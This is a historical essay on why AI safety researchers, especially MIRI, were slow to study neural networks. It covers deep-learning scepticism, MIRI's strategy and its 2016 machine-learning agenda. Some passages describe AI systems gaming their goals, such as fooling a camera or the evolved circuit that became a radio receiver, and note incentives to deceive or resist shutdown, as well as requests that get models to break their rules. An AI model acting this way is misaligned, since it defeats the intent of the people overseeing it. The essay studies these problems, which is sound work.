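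François Chollet made a similar case from inside the field. He worked at Google and had written Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras Blog in May 2017, he described a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations and argued that such chains cannot express most computer programs. He thought that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a network to read a description and produce the code. He considered programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw at ...".

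Even Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the work on AlexNet, had doubts about back-propagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's numbers during training. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces a news report from that September in which he said, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Other scientists at the same conference replied that back-propagation still had a core role. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review (2017) wrote that nearly every recent advance relied on a thirty-year-old breakthrough, and that AI had "serious limitations" to confront. Hinton's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a scientist can urge students to look for a better method without expecting the current one to fail.

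Marcus and Chollet both saw some use in deep learning. Marcus compared it to a power screwdriver, a good tool but not the only one a builder needs. He wanted to combine it with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A safety researcher who accepted all ten of his objections could still have expected neural networks to be part of an advanced system, and so have thought them worth some study.

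### How the objections have fared

The objection about reasoning has fared worst. Chollet had said that neural networks could not learn to write programs, but people now routinely use language models to turn written descriptions into working software, and AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A defender of Chollet could point out that these systems write out intermediate steps, run their own programs and check the results, instead of producing an answer in one smooth transformation. That makes them a little like the hybrids Marcus wanted, although neural networks write the programs they run.

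The objection about data was partly right. Training a language model still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a trained model can use a made-up word after seeing one definition, as GPT-3 already could in 2020. According to Marcus, Hinton's main worry was that back-propagation depended on examples labelled by people. Language models still use back-propagation, but they largely avoid this dependence because they learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text.

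Weak transfer has become a much smaller problem, since a single model can now translate, write code and explain physics. Researchers still argue about whether such models can reason far beyond their training data or have seen so much that few questions fall outside it. Brittleness has been the most persistent problem. Small deliberate changes to a picture can still fool an image classifier, and carefully worded requests can still get a language model to break its rules. Models have become far more capable despite these weaknesses.

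Some people still doubt that deep learning will lead to general AI. In *Invitation for bets*, a forum discussion from 2026, one sceptic offers to bet against significant automation of work in the near future. The sceptic accepts that language models have become important in coding and some mathematical research, but thinks these two subjects suit them unusually well. In 2017, Chollet had said that even coding was beyond deep learning.

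### What people could see at each date

Marcus and Chollet wrote after five years of rapid progress. A safety researcher choosing a topic in 2013 had much less evidence for or against deep learning.

| Date | Result | Reason to expect more | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | A network that learned from examples beat carefully hand-designed vision systems | It only labelled pictures, and needed over a million examples |
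| 2013–2015 | DeepMind's Atari player | The same design learned dozens of games from the screen image and the score | It learned each game separately, and small changes to a game could defeat such programs |
| Early 2016 | AlphaGo | It beat top professionals at Go years earlier than most experts expected | Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo also relied on a conventional search through possible moves |
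| June 2017 | The transformer, a new network design from Google | It translated better than earlier networks and took less time to train | Its inventors had tested it on little besides translation |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | It became superhuman in three days without studying any human games | It was still limited to Go |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | It learned only to predict the next word, yet could answer some questions and summarize text | It did most of these tasks badly |

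Until 2017, deep learning's best results were in perception and games. It was already improving translation and speech recognition, but GPT-2 was the first clear sign that one network could learn many different language skills without separate training for each. The transformer's early significance is easy to overrate in hindsight, because in June 2017 it looked like a better translation system.

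A few informed people did expect much more. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) discusses the forecasts of DeepMind's Shane Legg, and cites rapid progress and wide disagreement among experts as reasons to consider safety. But doubt was more common, and the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues that year thought it would take 45 years for machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task.

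### What safety researchers expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectations matter more than most people's because he shaped MIRI's view of the danger. His writing at the time shows little confidence in any existing approach. In a 2008 blog post he mocked people who still promoted neural networks as a revolutionary idea after 30 years. He also said that traditional symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

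AlphaGo changed Yudkowsky's estimate of how much time was left before general AI. In a Facebook post of 27 January 2016, after the news that it had beaten the European Go champion 5–0, he called the result a real sign that general AI might be near, which he did not consider computer chess or self-driving cars to be. He thought the result suggested that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing algorithms captured some of its foundations, but he did not conclude that deep learning itself would lead to general AI. He wrote that the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to program.

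Two of Yudkowsky's later pieces show how hard it was to interpret the evidence as it arrived. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) commented on the match against Lee Sedol during the third game, and he then had to add that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated the article. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), he wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He also admitted that he would not have predicted its success and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. The admission is credible partly because it was embarrassing, although he used it to argue that AI could improve even more suddenly than he had thought.

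MIRI as a whole also changed its forecasts. In its 2017 strategy post, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought general AI was more likely to come soon. It gave four main reasons:

- AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talented people.
- General AI was now the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI.
- Groups working towards it were showing clearer signs of profitability.
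- AlphaGo had beaten top players without any new conceptual breakthrough.

AlphaGo's success was the only direct evidence of what deep learning could do. MIRI's researchers were impressed that existing techniques had scaled to a game as hard as Go with so few obstacles. They moderately raised their probability that general AI would arrive by 2035, but still thought it quite likely that it would not arrive by then.

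The same post gives the best direct evidence that doubt about deep learning affected MIRI's choice of research. Shorter timelines led the staff to give more weight to the possibility that general AI would resemble the machine learning of the time, and this changed their research priorities somewhat. Their earlier expectations had therefore probably influenced their priorities too. But MIRI added that it had already been moving in this direction for other reasons.

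Later recollections are less reliable. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a forum user called Yarrow recalled Yudkowsky saying in about 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. On 18 January 2026, after finding some of the old Facebook exchanges, Yarrow added a note saying that the recollection got important details wrong and should be treated as unreliable. The recollection also fits badly with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. The reviewer Clara Collier, quoted in the same discussion, makes the milder claim that he was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and later admitted the mistake. Her claim fits the dated posts better.

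Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied to Yarrow that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien said that Yudkowsky had guesses about which methods would work but thought any sufficiently powerful system would be extremely hard to make safe. Sabien doesn't claim to speak for Yudkowsky, and was defending an employer during a fundraiser. But if the account is right, doubt about deep learning is a weaker explanation for the late turn, since someone whose view of the danger doesn't depend on the method has less reason to choose research based on which method they expect to succeed. MIRI's 2017 post suggests that such expectations still had some influence on its choice of research.

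### Ten researchers and a 20% chance

Suppose ten safety researchers in 2014 agreed that deep learning had a 20% chance of leading to general AI. If they divided their effort in proportion, two of them would work on neural networks. If they put the chance at only 5%, neural networks would get half of one researcher's time.

The field was so small that it might have had nobody working on neural networks just by chance. Soares and Fallenstein's plan of December 2014 relied mainly on the work of six people. If each of them had an independent 20% chance of choosing neural networks, the probability that none did would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. For ten people it would be about 11%. However, colleagues at one institute influence each other's choices, so the lack of work on neural networks was probably not just luck.

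Effort also need not be proportional to probability. A proportional split is best if each doubling of the number of people working on a method brings the same extra benefit. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of the number of people, the best split puts only about 0.6 of a person on neural networks. If every extra person adds the same amount, and the two kinds of work are otherwise equally useful, all ten should work on the more likely alternative, so a 20% chance is compatible with doing no work on deep learning.

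This calculation assumes that the other 80% belonged to a single rival method that the ten could study instead, but in 2014 nobody could say what that method would be. The main alternative at MIRI was theory, which supporters hoped would be useful whatever methods general AI used. A researcher who expected theory to be useful in every case, and experiments on neural networks in only one case out of five, would choose theory. That choice depends much more on confidence in theory than on doubt about deep learning, so raising the 20% to 40% might not change it.

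Another defence of the early researchers is that work on the networks of 2014 might not have carried over to later systems, and some of it would not have. Marcus cites a 2017 study in which recurrent networks, then the standard design for language, failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways. Transformers replaced them in most language research within a few years. But OpenAI later trained ChatGPT partly with a version of the human-feedback method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues had tried on Atari games. Researchers would also have gained skills from experiments that remained useful even when particular results did not carry over.

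Yudkowsky thought useful work was already possible by 2017. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, his essay from that October, cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and both of MIRI's agendas as evidence. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes his warning that people who refuse to act under uncertainty will, at best, act too late to help much. He was writing about uncertainty over when general AI would arrive, but the argument applies equally well against waiting to be sure that deep learning would lead to it.

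As a small group, the early researchers could also reasonably have left deep learning to others and chosen agent foundations, which far fewer people were working on. This would have worked fairly well for brittleness, since machine learning researchers had been studying how to fool networks since 2013. It was less likely to work for the problem of systems that pursue goals nobody intended, because most machine learning researchers thought that problem could wait.

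### How much of the lag doubt can cover

Honest doubt about deep learning can by itself explain why only a minority of safety researchers worked on neural networks for so long. Under the proportional rule, most researchers would work on them only once deep learning seemed more likely than not to lead to general AI. Few people had strong grounds to believe this before GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which is about when the lag ended.

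The near absence of such work in the early years is harder to explain. In 2013, with little more than AlexNet to go on, a researcher could reasonably have put the chance below 10%, which in a group of six would justify about half a person's time. A figure that low became harder to defend after the Atari results and very hard after AlphaGo. The first hires behind MIRI's machine learning agenda arrived before AlphaGo, so it cannot have started the change, though it may have sped it up.

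That leaves roughly 2014 and 2015, when people with ordinary doubts about deep learning would still have had reason to want one or two safety researchers working on neural networks, and the field had almost none. Doubt about whether deep learning would succeed doesn't easily explain this shortfall, though the separate belief that such systems could never be made safe might. The shortfall was also only one or two people, so a single researcher's interests could account for most of it.

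## The reasons safety groups gave for their choices

MIRI gave three reasons for its choices at the time: nobody could make deep learning safe, industry would study existing systems anyway, and some research might bring dangerous AI closer. If these were the real reasons, a bigger budget or more graphics cards would have done little to change those choices.

### Doing what industry would not

In August 2015 a reader asked what MIRI would do that Google would not, given Google's money, programmers and new AI ethics board. MIRI (2015) replied in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* that it did fundamental theoretical research that almost nobody else was pursuing.

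This answer combines the ideas of neglect and comparative advantage. A problem is neglected if few people work on it relative to its importance. Neglect matters because the first researchers on a topic usually find the easiest results, so each extra person tends to add less than the one before. A group has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up less other work to do it than other groups would. Suppose a machine learning researcher can produce six useful experiments or three useful theorems a year, while a mathematician can produce one experiment or two theorems. The machine learning researcher is better at both. But the mathematician gives up two theorems to produce an experiment, while the machine learning researcher gives up only half of one, so the mathematician should stick to theorems.

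The same method gives the value of one more person. Suppose that progress on a topic grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, that 100 people study the reliability of neural networks, and that four study the theory of safe AI. One more person on neural networks adds √101 − √100, or about 0.05 units of progress. A fifth theorist adds √5 − √4, or about 0.24. Theory would be the better choice even if a unit of theoretical progress were worth only a quarter as much as a unit of progress on neural networks.

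The result depends on which researchers we count. If 99 of the 100 are trying to reduce ordinary errors and only one studies systems that pursue goals nobody intended, a second person on that problem adds √2 − √1, or about 0.41. This makes neural networks the better choice, although nothing about theory has changed.

MIRI looked for problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) imagined a computer the size of Jupiter with the sole goal of making as much diamond as possible. Programmers already know in principle how to make such a computer score well at answering questions about pictures. It can consider every possible program that might be producing the questions and scores, discard those that don't fit what it has seen, and give the answers that the rest predict will score well. But the computer gets no score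 for making diamond. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still recognize them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write a program that could do this on a computer of any size.

MIRI narrowed the problems this question produced to those that mathematicians could already make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. It regarded deep learning as a powerful way to solve in practice what researchers already knew how to solve in principle. Such work mattered for making AI more capable, but MIRI gave it a lower priority for making AI safe. One precedent it gave was chess. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfectly, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later.

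This plan assumed that industry would look after the safety of neural networks. MIRI had some reason to think so in 2015, since company researchers were already trying to make deep networks more transparent and reduce their error rates. But MIRI also reported that most people in industry were not working on aligning AI with human values, and that no academic was doing so full-time. Even at the end of 2016, the leading AI companies employed only a handful of safety researchers. Experiments on whether learning systems pursue unintended goals were therefore about as neglected as theory.

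Comparative advantage is a better defence of MIRI's focus on mathematics, because its mathematicians would have been slow at experiments. But MIRI hired most of them after it chose mathematics, so their skills cannot explain the original choice. Also, specializing in theorems makes sense only if somebody else is doing the experiments.

The second assumption was that theory would be useful whatever kind of AI came first. MIRI compared its work to probability theory, which helps people analyse many AI systems although nobody tries to build a perfect probabilistic reasoner. In 2014 people mostly asked MIRI how its research could matter when nobody knew what design advanced AI would have. By 2015 they were asking how it could matter when Google was obviously going to use neural networks. MIRI gave much the same answer to both questions, which was consistent but meant that evidence about neural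 networks could do little to change its plan.

In 2018 MIRI acknowledged that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theories, but said they were not supposed to, because the purpose of the work was to clear up MIRI's own confusion about how reasoning works. Some safety researchers who favour experiments doubt that any technique from the late 2000s, theoretical or practical, would have remained useful after deep learning arrived. They think the lasting benefit of starting early would have been more people, since a larger group in 2009 would have produced many more professors by 2022.

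MIRI heard several objections in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. At the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky explains that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often agreed that MIRI was doing the wrong things. MIRI (2014) later summarized the disagreements. Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest safety problems, if they turned out to matter, would be easier to solve later with help from more advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that by then there might not be enough time.

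Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what academics could do. They thought it was enough to describe a problem in plain English, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone else. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, a small group would have achieved more by describing problems and recruiting people to work on them than by trying to formalize them itself. The two later helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took that approach.

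Amodei went further in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), which records his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems and can be done like any other machine learning research. This view could support either side. If safety research improves products, companies have a reason to pay for it without help from a nonprofit. But his view also implies that safety researchers could have begun useful experiments without waiting for a new theory.

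### The fear of speeding up AI

Safety research can backfire if it helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. Safety work on neural networks looks risky by this standard, because a method that makes a network do what people want also makes it easier to sell. There is little evidence that MIRI avoided neural networks for this reason, though it could have been a good one.

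In 2017 MIRI announced that some exploratory research would stay private until at least late that year. It wanted to lower the risk of hastening general AI, which would leave less time for safety research. It also wanted to spare its researchers from weighing the dangers of every new result. In 2018 it adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside MIRI unless it specifically decided to release them.

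Danger was only one of MIRI's reasons for its 2018 policy. MIRI also thought that its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. Some researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

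MIRI could not tell in advance whether publishing its insights would speed up AI, and it explained the danger with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers faster, so its discoverer could publish it without speeding up AI. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the invention of machine learning.

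Neither announcement discouraged hands-on work. In 2017 MIRI was hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and in 2018 it was looking for more engineers to write software in private. The worry applied more to theory than to experiments on existing systems, since a deep insight into how reasoning works might suggest a new kind of AI. MIRI thought its insights would be less dangerous if deep learning was already close to general AI, because they would come too late to help the companies much. By this reasoning, a safety researcher in 2014 had more reason to hesitate over publishing a theorem than over training a small network.

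The worry is older than 2017. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it in 2016, and that it had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier MIRI theory of how an idealized agent should choose. In 2017 MIRI also mentioned having kept research private before. Secret experiments on neural networks would make the lag look longer than it was, but both of Salamon's examples are theoretical work.

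MIRI did not give the fear of speeding up AI as a reason for choosing theory in either of its long 2015 defences of its research. *What just happened?* similarly concludes, from other evidence, that the aim of advancing safety faster than capabilities was a background consideration that did little to guide MIRI. In its account, the aim became much more important as effective altruists, who tend to justify research directly by its consequences, gained influence in the field.

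Later events showed that the fear was reasonable. ChatGPT, which was trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method from the Atari experiments, drew a great deal of new money into AI after its release in 2022. In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that people would have developed it eventually anyway, and that researchers learn more about how a simple safety method fails by building it than by speculating. His rough guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

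Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. He was counting AI investment broadly, at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. Habryka still expected the extra money to do more harm than most AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

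They also disagreed about how much human feedback had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano thought that training it to imitate good example conversations would have worked about as well. *What just happened?* cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence against this. In the experiment, people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. This is good evidence that the method made models more useful, but weaker evidence that safety researchers made anything happen sooner, because somebody else might have adopted the method soon afterwards.

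Christiano also thought holding back was dangerous, because if nobody made models easy to use, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush. *What just happened?* replies that safety researchers have used this kind of argument to justify faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, and that speeding up all three now would leave very little to limit progress later.

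This dispute came too late to have caused the lag. But it shows that a researcher in 2014 could reasonably have feared helping industry, since one of the first safety experiments on deep learning led to a commercial product.

Safety researchers now argue about whether to work for the leading AI companies. In an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that the companies' staff have far more information and resources than the public. A month earlier, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described the dilemma of former colleagues, who may be replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and may take part in enormous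 harm if they continue.

Neither objects to research on advanced AI systems. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design, and Benton was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' models. Their advice is about whom to work for, so it would not have given a researcher at an independent nonprofit in 2014 a reason to avoid neural networks.

### The belief that deep learning could not be made safe

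In 2002, Bird and Layzell had a program evolve a design for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the designs turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the components that human engineers rely on.

MIRI used this case in 2015 to argue that testing alone can't make a powerful system safe. Testing the program in a simulation without radio waves would have given the researchers no warning that it could find such a solution. MIRI wanted the designers of smarter-than-human AI to understand why the search for a solution would produce only acceptable ones. It observed that engineers were making deep networks more capable without knowing why the networks worked so well.

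In MIRI's fundraising appeal of autumn 2016, Soares wrote that people could make safe only a small fraction of the vast number of possible designs for smarter-than-human AI. He thought developers were unlikely to find one of these designs unless they understood fairly well how their systems reasoned. MIRI therefore hoped to inspire new AI techniques that were easier to understand, so that developers would have better designs to choose from when they built the first general AI. By 2018 MIRI expected that a general AI built on principles similar to those of existing systems would be "too opaque to align in practice", even after major progress on making existing systems more robust.

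In a forum discussion from about 2021, a critic wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's public communication, agreed that this was true in two ways. Yudkowsky had expected some approach other than neural networks or traditional symbolic AI to reach milestones such as winning at Go. And because MIRI thought that deep learning could not be made safe, it had looked for kinds of AI that could be. It expected to fail, but thought that success would be valuable enough to justify the attempt.

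A bet like this can be sensible even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a new approach has a 5% chance of working and would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, an expected reduction of one point. If experiments on neural networks have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by three points, their expected reduction is 1.5 points, and they are the better bet. If their chance is only 10%, their expected reduction is 0.3 points, and the new approach is better. The choice of theory therefore depended as much on pessimism about neural networks as on hope for a new approach.

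Bensinger was just as pessimistic about deep learning as before, so he thought its success had not refuted MIRI's main claim. He thought computer scientists could make deep networks safe with enough time, but he doubted that they would manage it before somebody built an AI that could destroy the world. The critic was more hopeful, and thought that a network's behaviour depends much more on its training data and environment than on its design. On that view, developers could make a system safer by controlling what it learns from.

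A donor's offer of compute and engineers will not persuade someone to train deep networks if they believe such networks can't be made safe in time. This belief also isn't clearly the same as picturing AI as a utility maximizer. Bird and Layzell's program was nothing like a superintelligent agent, and someone who expects advanced AI to have no fixed goals can still refuse to rely on a machine whose workings nobody understands.

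At MIRI, though, the two ideas were closely connected. According to the summary of the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky thought that safe AI would need a "transparent utility function", and that statistical guarantees based on good behaviour so far would not be enough. In 2015 MIRI sketched a capable AI as a program that models the world, predicts the results of its plans, and carries out one with a highly rated outcome. This is close to a utility maximizer, and opacity is much more alarming in a machine that may have a hidden goal of its own.

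Opacity is also an odd reason to ignore neural networks, since it could equally be a reason to study what happens inside them. In 2015 MIRI noted that many researchers were already building tools to make networks more transparent, and that their shortcomings were "being addressed over time". Anyone who prefers theory also has to believe that this work will not succeed soon enough. Amodei and Steinhardt had disputed a similar belief in 2013. They thought that examining the internal state of a question-answering AI should not be too hard, while Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later.

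Christiano rejected the pessimism more directly. *What just happened?* describes his case for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning general AI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He disagreed both with those who thought useful work had to wait until more was known about what powerful AI would look like, and with those who thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. *What just happened?* argues that he overlooked a third possibility, which is to use a better theory of intelligence to make neural networks safe. If that is possible, MIRI's theory could be valuable even though its bet on a different kind of AI failed.

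MIRI also had trouble explaining its pessimism to sympathetic outsiders. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had many conversations about why MIRI expected disaster unless there was progress on its theory, but he often heard no clearly stated reasons.

Other safety researchers doubt that mathematics could have produced a rival to deep learning. In the 1980s, many computer vision researchers approached vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and control theory. Able people worked on it for years, but object recognition remained unsolved until neural networks learned it from large collections of pictures. Most progress in deep learning has come from trying things and measuring the results, often without a theory to explain why they worked. These critics conclude that researchers can't choose a method because they like the mathematics. Even if deep learning needs replacing,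 the replacement may not be the one theorists prefer.

MIRI wanted a method that was as general as neural networks and much easier to make safe. It was not trying to beat them at sorting pictures, and in 2018 it said its alternative did not need to match them for efficiency or ease of use. But a company would then have to accept slower or less convenient AI in return for safety, and a mathematical result alone would not persuade it to.

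### Reasons and rationalizations

MIRI's fullest explanations date from 2015 to 2018, but Timelines Wiki dates MIRI's turn to mathematics to 2013. The explanations are therefore better evidence of why MIRI continued with theory than of why it started. The October 2013 meeting is closer to the original decision, and Yudkowsky was already arguing there that statistical methods could not guarantee safety. The 2015 and 2016 explanations were also part of appeals for donations, which gave MIRI a reason to emphasize that nobody else was doing its work. The 2018 explanation was partly an attempt to recruit engineers.

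One passage from 2018 suggests a simpler motive. MIRI thought that, besides a wish to improve humanity's chances of survival, most of its staff probably shared a taste for understanding the foundations of the universe. Many had this taste before they arrived. People like that would readily accept an argument that the world needed more theory. Even if the argument is right, they might have done theory without it.

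If people act for a reason, they should change course when the facts behind it change. The neglectedness argument does fairly well on this test. After *Concrete Problems* came out in 2016, MIRI spent less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on working with particular researchers at the leading companies. By 2018 it thought that most activity motivated by AI safety was some form of outreach, and that it no longer had an advantage there. It had given up work once central to the organization because others were now doing it. Its preference for theory can't be tested the same way, because few others took up agent foundations.

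MIRI adopted a policy of secrecy because it feared speeding up AI. It expected secrecy to lose it recruits, donations and useful criticism, and these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. Its willingness to accept them suggests the fear was sincere. But secrecy also freed researchers from writing up their results, which Soares already thought took too much of their time.

Arguments about the effect of one more researcher are particularly easy to fit to a conclusion one already prefers. As *What just happened?* points out, the future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred project helps. The history mainly criticizes safety researchers at AI companies who found reasons to build more capable models, but a theorist could reason the same way. Bengio admits that, during the years when he played down the danger of AI, he believed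 what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

The belief that deep learning could not be made safe is the hardest of the three to test, because it concerns systems that nobody had built. The belief seems to have been neither unanimous nor absolute at MIRI in 2016. Three of its researchers took up an agenda on making advanced machine learning systems safe in the same year that Soares made his case to donors for more principled methods.

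## MIRI's attempt to work on machine learning, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, MIRI adopted a machine learning agenda, received far more money and began hiring software engineers, while its leaders and their view of the danger from AI stayed much the same. If a lack of money or skills had kept it from working on neural networks, it would probably have been doing much more of that work by 2020.

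MIRI (2016) announced in May 2016 that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". The three researchers wanted to know what would follow if fairly simple methods led to general AI, because progress in deep learning suggested that such methods could be very powerful and general. MIRI regarded this work as preparation for a pessimistic scenario, in which general AI comes soon and rests on principles no clearer than those of deep learning at the time.

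The agenda was about machine learning, but it did not call for much training of networks. That August, MIRI (2016) gave its goal as "formal models and theoretical tools" for very capable systems that resembled existing ones. MIRI was thus applying a familiar method to a new subject. The researchers moved some way from the utility maximizer, as they mainly considered an AI that carries out a limited task and stops when the result is good enough. But many of the problems they studied still came from imagining what a very capable system would do to raise its score.

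### The eight problems

The agenda's main paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), sets out eight problems. Most of the examples below come from MIRI's announcement and a talk Taylor gave that summer.

| Problem | What the researchers wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A system that notices when its training examples do not settle a new case | Asking a person about a tank in unfamiliar weather |
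| Robust human imitation | A system that does a complex task the way a person would | Drawing like a person, with no oddities too subtle for a checker to spot |
| Informed oversight | A system that helps people judge its work | Writing a story and reporting whether any of it is plagiarized |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A goal about the world, not about the system's sensors | Putting a strawberry in the room instead of fooling the camera |
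| Conservative concepts | New examples of a thing that avoid strange borderline cases | Making burritos of normal size, even if tiny ones are cheaper |
| Impact measures | A general way to limit side effects | Building a house without tearing down the neighbours' for materials |
| Mild optimization | A system that does not try too hard | Settling for a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no reason to seek resources or deceive people | Having no motive to cause or prevent its own shutdown |

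To explain inductive ambiguity, Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so it has only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The photographs fitted at least two concepts, and nothing in them showed which one the army meant.

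A learner could avoid this mistake by keeping every rule that fits its examples. Suppose it starts with the four rules below, all of which fit the army's photographs.

| Call a tank Soviet if... | Soviet tank on a cloudy day | American tank on a sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| the picture is bright | American | Soviet |
| it has a Soviet shape | Soviet | American |
| both are true | American | American |
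| either is true | Soviet | Soviet |

The rules disagree about the Soviet tank on a cloudy day, so the learner asks a person, who answers "Soviet". That eliminates the first and third rules. The remaining two disagree about the American tank on a sunny day, so the learner asks again and is left with the rule about shape. It has asked two questions and made no mistakes. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with *n* rules, one of them correct, needs at most *n* − 1 questions if the answers are reliable.

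In the talk, which MIRI later published, Taylor described a more general version called "Knows What It Knows" learning. Each rule gives a probability, and the learner asks for help when the plausible rules' probabilities differ by more than a set margin. This works for a small set of rules or for some very simple kinds of rule, but the set must include the correct rule from the start, and the real world is too complicated for that. Adding more rules creates a different problem. A network the size of AlexNet can express so many rules that some of those fitting the training pictures will give different answers for almost any new picture, so the learner would have to ask about nearly everything.

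Taylor tried to relax the requirement. The learner gives each rule *f* a starting probability *Q*(*f*), while *P*(*f*) is the probability the rule should have. Taylor assumed only that *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule, where *k* is a fixed number. If *k* is 10, a rule that should have a probability of 30% must get at least 3%. This allows the learner to be badly mistaken as long as it has not almost ruled out the truth. Early results suggested that such a learner could sometimes do well without catastrophic errors, but Taylor later thought the approach was probably a dead end.

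Other researchers were working on the same problem with real networks. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Gal and Ghahramani on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. If the network's answers vary a lot depending on which parts are off, its uncertainty is probably high. MIRI could easily have afforded to test such a method on pictures like the army's. But its researchers considered even a reliable 95% success rate too low. They wanted guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes, which no experiment on a few thousand pictures could provide.

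### Why the agenda stalled

After leaving the work, Taylor, who had led the agenda, wrote in a personal account that progress was slow mainly because the problems were difficult. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong sense of how to solve them. In agent foundations, by contrast, researchers had good reason to expect that something like logical induction was possible before they found it.

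The problems also did not suit purely theoretical work, which Taylor strongly preferred. A mathematician can often recognize a good answer to a question in agent foundations, but it was unclear whether the strawberry problem even involved a mathematical statement to prove.

Taylor kept finding other work more rewarding. She turned to logical induction around September 2016, then to the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and from February to April 2017 to strategy and how groups form beliefs. She was officially in charge of the machine learning agenda during this time but mostly worked on other things, which she thought was largely the right choice. MIRI had announced that half its team would work on the agenda for at least a year, but Taylor had turned to other work after about four months.

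This is some of the most direct evidence that taste mattered. Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford and had a salary, colleagues and permission to work on the subject, and she did not cite a lack of money, compute or training as a reason for slow progress. But taste and difficulty are hard to separate, because people lose interest in problems they cannot solve. Someone who liked experiments might have made more progress on the same problems and stayed interested for longer.

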